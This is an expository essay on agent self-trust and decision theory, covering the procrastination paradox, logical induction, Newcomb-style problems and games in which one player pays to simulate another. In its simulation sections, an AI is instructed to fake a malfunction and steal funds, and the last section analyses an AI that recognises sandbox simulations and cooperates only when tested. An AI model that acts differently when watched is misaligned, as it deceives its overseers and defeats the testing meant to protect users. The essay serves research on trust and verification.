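Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. If it trusts its own future proofs, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it decides to wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

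Fallenstein and Soares observed that the Löbian obstacle keeps an agent limited to ZFC out of this trap. The agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. A fix for the obstacle has to let the agent trust its successors enough to hand over, but not so much that each one leaves the work to the next.

They reported a result of Fallenstein's that comes close. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is reliable about claims of the form "at every time step, such-and-such holds", provided a computer can check the claim at each step. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but "the AI eventually presses the button" can't, because no finite amount of waiting would refute it. Excluding claims of the second kind prevents the paradox. An agent can also use the sequence for goals in which later rewards count for less, because each finite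 stretch of time can be checked and everything after it can add only a known amount, which shrinks towards zero as the stretch gets longer.

It may seem impossible to go on descending forever, but one can build such a sequence with a countdown that never starts. Number all possible proofs, and let T_n be PA plus the axiom "if the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC is number *k*, then PA+(*k* − *n*) is consistent". Assuming ZFC is consistent, there is no such *k* and the axiom is true by default. T_n proves T_{n+1} consistent by considering two cases:

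- If ZFC has no contradiction, T_{n+1} has none either, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- If there is a first contradiction, number *k*, then PA+(*k* − *n*) is consistent by the axiom of T_n, and it proves everything T_{n+1} does. (T_n can check directly that *k* isn't too small for the subtraction.)

The drawback is that the agent has to change its axioms at every handover and can never approve an exact copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, calls designs of this type waterfalls. In Marcello's Waterfall, the agent trusts later agents to achieve goals and falls into the procrastination paradox, which the Consistency Waterfall avoids.

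A further repair, model polymorphism, does allow exact copies. In the original version, the agent's axioms include a symbol κ for an unspecified number of remaining steps. If a copy proves a claim about κ, the agent may accept the same claim about κ − 1. The agent can therefore trust a copy's future decisions, but only for some of its goals, and it can't trust a copy about the decision the agent faces now. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs.

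The workshop summary gives two cases that this limit leaves unsolved. In the first, an agent faces a hard decision and sees that a copy of itself, in the same situation, has already worked out what to do. Adopting that choice would save time, but the agent can't prove it safe. In the second, the agent finds a note in its own notebook that it proved a theorem last week. If the notebook doesn't contain the proof, the agent can't conclude that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "I have proved that this is provable" as if it had the proof. That deals with the notebook case, but not with the case of the copy or the original obstacle.

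A commenter on the summary *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* objected that agents shouldn't always trust their copies. Suppose a reliable predictor told an agent that it was about to take action *a*. The agent would reason that it takes only safe actions, conclude that *a* was safe, and take it, although nobody had checked *a*. The summary then added the condition that the copy must have decided for itself. The procrastinating agent goes wrong in much the same way, because each version relies on a check that no version makes.

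### Probabilities that defer to later probabilities

Someone who expects to think about a question for another week usually trusts next week's opinion more than today's, even without proof that it will be right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of this attitude. It describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes more. The probabilities work like market prices, and no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor's expected future prices for some kind of statement kept exceeding its current prices, a trader could profit by buying today and selling later, so today's price has to match the expected future price.

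The self-trust theorem concerns a threshold *p*. Write P_n(φ) for the probability of φ on day *n*, E_n for an average taken with that day's probabilities, and f(*n*) for a later day. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

E_n[φ × I] ≳ *p* × E_n[I]

Here I indicates whether the later probability P_f(n)(φ) is above *p*. For some small margin δ, it is 0 up to *p*, rises steadily to 1 at *p* + δ, and stays at 1 after that. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above *p*, the inductor's current probability for φ is at least *p*.

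Suppose the inductor is estimating the probability that some very large number is prime, and today it considers 90% and 20% equally likely as its later estimate. Today's probability should then be about 55%, the average of the two. Let *p* be 0.8 and δ be 0.05, so that I is 1 in the 90% case and 0 in the 20% case. The right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The left-hand side is today's probability that the later estimate is 90% and the number is prime, so this must be at least about 0.4. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the 90% case gives a probability of at least about 80% that the number is prime, given that the later estimate is 90%. With *p* at 0.85 the same calculation gives 85%, and a smaller δ allows a larger *p*, which can bring the bound as close to 90% as one likes.

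The margin is needed because exact deference would fail for some statements, such as "on day f(*n*), the inductor will give this sentence a probability below one half". If the later probability is one half or more, the sentence is false, so an inductor that supposed exactly this should give it probability 0, not one half. A smooth threshold avoids the conflict because the later probability can be so close to one half that I is nearly 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs.

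The later day can be as far off as one likes. If f(*n*) is 2^*n*, the inductor on day 100 defers to its beliefs on a day whose number has 31 digits, after vastly more computation. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't give a day by which the shortfall is small, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. The theorem also covers only later stages of the same algorithm, so a successor with a different design would need a separate argument.

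### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have traditionally explained deference to an expert, whether one's own future self or someone else, with a principle called Reflection. Under this principle, an agent that learns the expert's probabilities should adopt them. The principle fails when the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) showed that Reflection becomes inconsistent for experts who are unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose an expert's probabilities are π, but the expert is only 90% sure of this. Someone who learns that the expert's probabilities are π must be 100% sure that they are π, yet Reflection requires that person to be 90% sure. Under a weaker principle, New Reflection, one adopts the probabilities the expert would have after being told what its own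 probabilities are. This removes the contradiction, but the principle is so weak that one can satisfy it while regarding the expert as an anti-expert.

In its journal abstract, *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of your own. In terms of probabilities, this means that for any quantity X and any number *t*, if you suppose that the expert's estimate of X is at least *t*, your own estimate must also be at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues proved that this is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

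You can defer in this sense without adopting the expert's probabilities. The LessWrong post *local trust* illustrates this with an expert called Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. Suppose Alice is equally likely to put the chance of rain at 20%, 75% or 95%, and you think the true chances in those cases are 10%, 70% and 98%. A ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Your own estimate is the average of the three true chances, about 59%, so you wouldn't buy. Alice would buy at 75% and at 95%. When she buys, it rains 84% of the time, for an average gain of 12 cents. She buys two times in three, so letting her decide is worth 8 cents to you on average. You would do better if you could overrule her when she says 75%, but you have to choose whether to let her decide before hearing her estimate.

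An agent considering a handover also has to decide before it knows what the successor will think. The self-trust theorem has nearly the same form as this definition. In both, if the agent supposes that the better-informed party's estimate is high, its own estimate under that supposition must be high now. The definition requires this exactly and for every quantity, while a logical inductor satisfies it approximately and eventually. Both assume that the expert's opinions will serve the goals of whoever defers, so Alice's accuracy would be no reason to let her decide if she were selling the tickets.

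### Leaving the successor unmodified

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications. It applies to an agent and its later self, and to a person deciding whether an AI system needs changing.

Their starting point is Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares at MIRI had earlier been less hopeful about probabilities, noting that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. The two points are compatible, since an agent that escapes the Löbian obstacle can still trust its successors too much.

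Demski and colleagues studied agents that use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never gains by modifying itself, because it could have included the same behaviour in its original plan. The researchers found this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no later decision requires trust.

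In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately, and trust can fail. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability *q* to having pressed green the first time, then at the second choice green is worth 10*q* dollars in expectation and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below one third. An agent with such beliefs would have reason to modify itself so that it always chose green.

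The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the second kind of agent has no reason to modify itself. The agent knows that its later self will pick the action with the highest expected payoff, though not which action that will be. Forcing a particular action can't improve on the best one, so the agent leaves the choice open. The assumptions exclude coordination problems like the one with the buttons and limit each modification to changing one decision.

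It also requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as any action it could force now. Suppose the agent expects the later choice to be worth 8, but mistakenly values one action at 10. It will then want to force that action, even if its later self would have seen the mistake. Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

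Demski and colleagues would like a realistic account of agents that haven't finished computing. They start from logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for commitments. They conjecture that further conditions on those beliefs would give a more realistic theorem, but they have not yet proved one.

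## A predictor and an agent with different kinds of reasoning power

An agent that hands over to a successor has to trust choices it can't foresee, whereas in Newcomb's problem another party has already predicted the agent's own choice. Before the agent chooses, a predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other, which is closed, holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote a famous paper about the problem in 1969. In the version in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

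| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* explains that someone who considers only what the choice can cause will take both boxes. The contents are already settled, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one. But because the predictor is accurate, this person leaves with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000.

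As with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking one box can yield more on average if the agent's choice and the prediction are linked. Suppose the closed box is full with probability *a* if the agent takes one box and *b* if it takes both. On average, one box yields 1,000,000*a* dollars and both yield 1,000,000*b* + 1,000, so taking one box yields more when *a* − *b* is more than 0.001. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, is accurate enough. Defenders of two-boxing reply that this calculation treats the choice as evidence about the box's contents, which the choice does not affect.

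### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the usual story, the predictor is far stronger than the agent. Gary Drescher devised a variant, "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power and can run the predictor's program from start to finish. The predictor can't run the agent, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and can reason about that in general terms.

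The agent uses updateless decision theory, so one would expect it to take one box, as it would have wanted to commit to doing. The simulation gets in the way:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the closed box is full.
2. The contents are now a known fact, which the agent doesn't regard as depending on its choice. Both boxes hold $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can't repeat the simulation, but it can work out lines 1 and 2. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty.

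The agent gets $1,000, and its simulation correctly shows an empty box. A program that takes one box without any reasoning would get $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily tell what it will do. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) found it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, as it also does in a game where two players each write down a number.

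### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev formalized Drescher's problem, and Patrick LaVictoire compared it with a version in which the agent gets the million. In both versions, one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of PA, and the stronger are those of the set theory ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound.

The agent follows a procedure that Soares and Fallenstein call proof-based UDT. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and it takes the action from the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

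In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, but this never leads an agent following this procedure to act on a wrong payoff if its proof system is sound. Suppose the system could prove that the agent won't take one box. It could then also prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,001,000", although one box never pays that much. The agent would act on this second proof and take one box, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

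### The lemma

Both versions rest on a lemma about programs that give one of two answers and that ZFC can quickly prove will stop. For each answer, ZFC has a short proof of this statement:

The program gives the answer if and only if PA proves that it does.

- If PA proves that the program gives the answer, then it does. ZFC can prove this because it can prove that PA is sound.
- If the program gives the answer, then PA proves it. The program stops, so PA can write out the whole run.

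The PA proof may be astronomically long, since it can contain every step of the run. The ZFC proof is short because it only has to show that the PA proof exists.

### A slower agent with stronger axioms

In LaVictoire's favourable version, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. The predictor searches PA proofs with no length limit until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. It fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one. For large enough N, the agent takes one box:

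1. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves it, and likewise for both boxes. (Apply the lemma to the agent.)
2. ZFC proves that the closed box is full if and only if the agent takes one box. (By line 1, the predictor will find a proof of what the agent does, and no proof of the opposite.)
3. ZFC proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" and "if the agent takes both, it gets $1,000".
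4. The agent finds no proof that an action pays more than line 3 allows. (Together with line 3, such a proof would show that the agent doesn't take that action, but the agent would then take it. ZFC would have proved something false.)
5. The agent finds the proof that one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

PA can prove each step of the agent's run, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The predictor then fills that box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

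Line 2 depends on both halves of the lemma. The predictor is guaranteed to find a correct proof because the run can be written out in PA, and it won't find a proof of a false statement first because PA is sound.

### A faster agent with weaker axioms

If the proof systems are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches all PA proofs using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines at once whether a search will ever succeed.

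The predictor is now the program that is certain to stop, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does, and the same holds for leaving it empty. From this, ZFC can work out what the agent will do:

1. Suppose the closed box is full. Then PA proves that it is full, and so proves "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000". The agent looks for this payoff first and takes both.
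2. Suppose the closed box is empty. Then PA proves that it is empty, and so proves "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000". PA is sound, so the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, or of $1,000 for one box. It takes both.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

Under each supposition, the argument uses the lemma to get from the contents of the box to a PA proof about them. It also uses ZFC's proof that PA is sound, which rules out wrong payoffs. The whole argument is short, so the predictor finds it and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

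*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gives the same two results for a stronger pair of searchers. The party using ZFC gets a halting oracle, and the party with weaker axioms gets an oracle one level more powerful. The outcomes therefore don't depend on one search being limited and the other unlimited.

### Why soundness matters more than speed

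The ZFC agent gets the million because it can prove, before it knows the prediction or its own choice, that the two will match. It only has to know that whatever PA proves is true, so it doesn't have to repeat the predictor's search.

The PA agent can't get this knowledge by searching longer. PA can't prove its own consistency, let alone ZFC's, so the agent can't rule out that the predictor will act on a proof of a false statement. Its extra computing power does let the agent compute the prediction. From that prediction, PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0", and no PA proof, however long, gives the agent a better reason to take one box.

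However, stronger axioms don't help an agent that is also fast enough to finish simulating the predictor. Suppose an agent uses ZFC and can run a predictor that searches PA proofs up to some limit. The agent would learn from the simulation whether the closed box is full and would take both boxes either way, getting $1,001,000 if it is full and $1,000 if it is empty. Because the agent always takes both, the predictor can't correctly prove that it takes only one, so the box stays empty.

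### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

The PA agent may be right to take both boxes, because it can't rule out that ZFC is inconsistent. If it is, the predictor could prove that the agent takes one box and also that it takes both, and would fill the box or leave it empty depending on which proof it found first. The agent could then infer nothing about the box's contents from its own choice, and taking both boxes would be worth an extra $1,000.

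The PA agent proves that taking one box pays $0 and never proves that it pays $1,000,000. Ignorance about ZFC doesn't explain this, because an agent that merely lacked grounds for trusting the predictor couldn't prove what one box pays. The PA agent treats the empty box as a fixed fact, although the box is empty only because the predictor deduced that the agent would take both.

A little doubt also seems too weak a reason to give up the million. If the agent gave even a 1% probability to the prediction matching its choice, and otherwise thought the two were unrelated, it would expect about $9,000 more from taking one box than from taking both. But replacing proofs with probabilities may not solve the problem. Suppose an agent is almost certain that it will take one box and that the predictor is consistent. It might reason that if it took both, the most likely explanation would be that the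 predictor's axioms were inconsistent. If an inconsistent predictor would put the million in the box whatever the agent chose, the agent would expect $1,001,000 from taking both.

Another defence is that the problem is unfair. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and what the predictor expects it to choose. Here it also depends on how the agent reaches its choice, since the predictor can't follow every program that takes one box. Participants in the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* disagreed about whether this excuses the agent. One replied that the problem captures part of real bargaining, so a good decision theory should handle it. Another suggested a long series of rounds, over which the predictor would eventually learn what the agent does regardless of the agent's code, so that only the agent's policy would matter.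 That answers the objection for repeated play, but in a single-round problem the predictor has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

If knowing the prediction causes the trouble, the agent could decide before it works the prediction out. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule for this in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). The predictor forecasts one box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent first spends a limited number of steps trying to derive the forecast, and takes both boxes if it derives a one-box forecast. Taking both boxes would then make a sound predictor wrong, so no such derivation exists within those steps. The agent may still be able to derive that if it takes one box, the predictor will have foreseen it. If it acts on that immediately, its decision may be simple enough for the predictor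 to follow.

Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent and predictor succeed. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable in this way, and Nesov answered that the proposal wasn't a complete decision procedure.

Deciding early enough can also be impossible if the agent has to find a proof first. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished by then, assumes it will take both boxes. Any proof about this predictor has to specify N. If N has no description shorter than its binary digits, the proof is at least about log₂ N bits long, and there are about N strings of that length to search. By the time the agent finds the proof, the N steps have run out. An agent that can prove how long its own search will take can succeed if N is enormous but has a very short description, such as a tower of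 exponents.

Learning from experience doesn't lead to taking one box either, at least for the standard design of agents that use a logical inductor's daily probabilities. This kind of agent occasionally tries a random action to see what happens. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the weaker predictor can't foresee these trials, so the contents of the box don't respond to them. The agent observes that taking both boxes always yields more, so it gradually takes both more often until it gets only $1,000 a round. Asymptotic decision theory instead evaluates a whole strategy, such as "always take one box", by substituting it for the agent's decisions everywhere in a model of the situation, including in the prediction. If the agent learns to use the correct model, it settles on taking one box. But the method works only with a finite list of models, and nobody had proved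 that it performs as well as intended in general.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor twice. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor much longer and applies the policy. For example, an agent that can compute a million days of beliefs might choose its policy on day 20. A predictor that can compute only 1,000 days can still repeat the first 20 and see which policy the agent chose.

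On day 20, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can recognise that the prediction will respond to its policy, and it chooses a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. The closed box is then always full, and the extra $1,000 from occasionally taking both boxes raises the agent's average to almost $1,000,050.

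The difference between axioms and computing power also largely disappears with logical inductors, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. The agent no longer needs a proof that the predictor's axioms are sound, but its early beliefs must be good enough for it to recognise the link between policy and prediction. Those beliefs might be nonsense on day 2, and by day 5,000 the agent might already know what is in the box. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose the day. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier stage to decide how to choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much, but leave more of the decision to poorly informed beliefs.

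## A trust game in which one player can simulate the other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem always makes a prediction, pays nothing to make it, and neither gains nor loses by it. A real party that can predict another usually has money at stake and has to decide whether the prediction is worth paying for. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other.

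In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
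|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts the AI | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble, it gets 150 from defecting and only 25 from cooperating. Alice can see this, so she walks out and both get nothing. In every equilibrium, Bobble defects at least one time in five, often enough to eliminate Alice's expected gain from trusting it.

Bobble then shares the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer 7 to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), so that she sees exactly what it will do before she decides. The model assumes that the AI can't tell whether she is simulating it, or can't act on that knowledge.

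Alice is the stronger reasoner here only at modeling her opponent. She can find out the AI's move in advance, but it can't find out hers. The AI may be far better than she is at everything else, including investing.

### Why both players randomise

Cooperation is stable only if both Alice and the AI, Bobble, are somewhat unpredictable. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save 7 by trusting Bobble without simulating it. But if she always did that, Bobble would switch to defection and take 150.

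A player randomises between two options only if they have the same expected payoff, and this condition determines the probabilities. Suppose the AI defects with probability *q*, and Alice simulates with probability *p* and trusts blindly the rest of the time.

1. Blind trust gives Alice 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.
2. Simulation gives her 25(1 − *q*) − 7, because she walks out if it shows a defection.
3. These are equal when 100*q* = 7, so the AI defects with probability 7/100.
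4. Cooperation gives Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defection gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, or 150(1 − *p*) on average.
5. These are equal when 1 − *p* = 25/150, so Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

Alice gets 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 on average and Bobble gets 25, so both do better than the 0 they get without simulation.

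The AI robs Alice when it defects and she trusts it without simulating it, which happens in about one deal in 86. Unlike FairBot, Alice can be exploited, but she has no reason to change that, because simulating every time would cost her, on average, exactly as much as it saved her. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as something like Alice's choice not to simulate the AI in a sixth of deals. In that paper, an agent trusts a partner when it checks on the partner less often, because checking takes time and effort.

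Being able to simulate the AI makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If the AI is certain to defect, a simulation only wastes 7, so Alice walks out without simulating it, and Bobble then has nothing to gain by changing the AI.

### Cheaper simulation doesn't mean more simulation

The same calculation works for other prices:

| Cost of simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average payoff | Bobble's average payoff |
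|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 13 | 13% | 5/6 | 8.75 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 5/6 | 1.25 | 25 |

Alice simulates equally often at each of these prices, because her probability of simulating has to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. Bobble defects less often when simulation is cheaper, because even a small risk of theft then makes it worth buying. If Bobble defected any more often, Alice would want to simulate every time.

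Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite number of prices, called breakpoints, at which the type of equilibrium can change. Between two neighboring breakpoints, the simulator can keep the same probabilities while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the price. The trust game has a breakpoint at 20, where the AI defects one time in five and Alice no longer gains anything. Above that price, she never simulates.

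Bobble therefore has a reason to bring the price below 20 but not to lower it further, since all the additional savings go to Alice. Alice does have to simulate more often when the temptation is larger. If the AI could steal 1,500 for Bobble instead of 150, she could trust it without simulating only one time in 60.

### Who gains from simulation

Simulation can help both players when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. Consider a version of the game in which the simulated player must announce a move first and stick to it. If every equilibrium of this version is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original, and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, then the game with simulation also has an equilibrium that is better for both than any original one. (The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally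 good replies, the other player gets the same payoff whichever one it picks.) The trust game qualifies because Bobble would announce cooperation and both players would get 25.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10. The simulated player pays the simulator 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. Without simulation, the simulator loses 0.8 per round on average. With free simulation, it matches the number and wins 1 every time.

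More surprisingly, simulation can help only the player being simulated. In this game, the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Simulated player picks left | Simulated player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulated player gets a higher payoff from left than from right, whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, the simulator therefore expects left and picks down, which gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. But if the simulator is going to simulate the other player before choosing, the simulated player can pick right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. The simulator would have been better off without the ability to simulate, even though using it was free and voluntary.

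Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people can start a business together that will earn each of them 100. The second partner will keep the money in an account with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. A wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, so without simulation the first partner won't guess and the business goes ahead. If the first partner can cheaply simulate the second, they can learn the password and use it to raise their payoff from 100 to 200. The second partner foresees this and refuses the deal, so cooperation in this example depends on the simulated player's privacy.

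In some games, the two players can cooperate only if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. With no reduction, the simulator gains too much and the other player opts out, while if the reduction is too large, the simulator opts out.

No simple rule sorts all games into these groups. Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without simulation is co-NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no fast method works for every game. Typical games are easier. If the payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

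### The advantage of committing first

If the simulator is paid to simulate, it always does. If simulating is free, there can also be equilibria in which it sometimes doesn't. When it always simulates, the simulated player's choice works like a public announcement, and the simulator can only pick the best reply. The simulated player is therefore what economists call the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits first, and the simulator is the follower, even though it is the better predictor.

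This did no harm in the trust game, since the best announcement for Bobble was also good for Alice. It matters more when the players disagree about how to divide a gain. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who knows that the other is simulating him can drive straight on, because the other will foresee this and swerve.

In Vladimir Slepnev's number-writing game, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent uses updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe how the human can reason from this alone. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since any higher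 number would get it nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1.

The human can't safely ask for all $10. If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

If neither player can predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, and 5 and 5 would be an obvious choice. The agent's ability to predict the human pushes the game towards the most unequal split. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage, which here comes from being unable to predict the agent.

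The agent might do better with a policy of always writing 5, because a human who knew about the policy would write 5 as well. But the human has to know about the policy before choosing, and can't simulate the agent to check that the policy exists. If the human has already settled on 9, the agent loses its dollar by writing 5. The stronger player therefore needs a way to make its policy believable to the weaker one.

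In their 2023 results, Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns and never carries out a threat that would hurt itself. They acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply. The results don't cover a simulator that could bind itself to refuse bad offers, because that ability would change the game.

### Randomness that the simulator can't predict

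Alice can predict Bobble's exact move from its source code only if she can also reproduce any random numbers it uses. A machine can draw these numbers from a physical process that no simulation will repeat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the simulator learns only the probability of each move. For example, if a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, knowing this doesn't help its opponent.

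Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Bob owns a robot. Alice and Bob get 20 each if she trusts it and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation costs 2. Simulation no longer helps, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose Bob plans to use a robot that always cooperates. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it.
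2. Bob can lower the figure further. At 85%, Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is 2, which just covers the simulation.
3. By the time she decides, she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back. She will still trust a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, the point at which her expected gain reaches 0.
4. Bob therefore goes down to 83.3%. Alice now loses 2 whenever she simulates, so she doesn't simulate.
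5. Without simulation, Bob prefers a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

Alice can recover cooperation if she has a safer option, such as trusting the robot partially by registering her business in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, but she loses 25 and he gains 25 if it defects. Full trust is now her best choice only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or 88.2%. Bob wants full trust, so he has the robot cooperate exactly that often. At that rate Alice expects to gain 5.9, more than the simulation costs.

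In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly uses the 88.2% robot and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. At a simulation price of 2, the indifference conditions imply that Bob uses the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. Their average payoffs are about 3.4 for Alice and about 17.2 for Bob.

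This works only if the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. If it could, Bob could have it defect against anything less than full trust, which would make partial trust worthless. Kovařík and colleagues proved that learning the probabilities creates no equilibrium better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The theorem assumes that the simulated player avoids responses that are worse for both players than some alternative. A weaker player with little insight into its partner can thus benefit from hiding some of its own choices.

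It can also help if the simulating player cannot predict the other's random choices. For example, a partner who picks a random password can let the other player simulate everything else without revealing the password. In some games, therefore, both players are better off if simulation reveals only the probabilities of the partner's moves, but not if it reveals the exact move.

### When the AI can recognise a simulation

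All these results depend on the simulated system behaving as it would in reality. Suppose instead that Bobble builds an AI that recognises a simulation with probability *d*, cooperates when it does, and defects otherwise. Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI fools her with probability *d* and earns Bobble 150*d* on average, compared with 25 for honest cooperation. Once *d* exceeds one sixth, defection is more profitable and no amount of simulation can deter it, so Alice walks out. If the AI could steal 1,500 instead of 150, the threshold would fall to one in 60.

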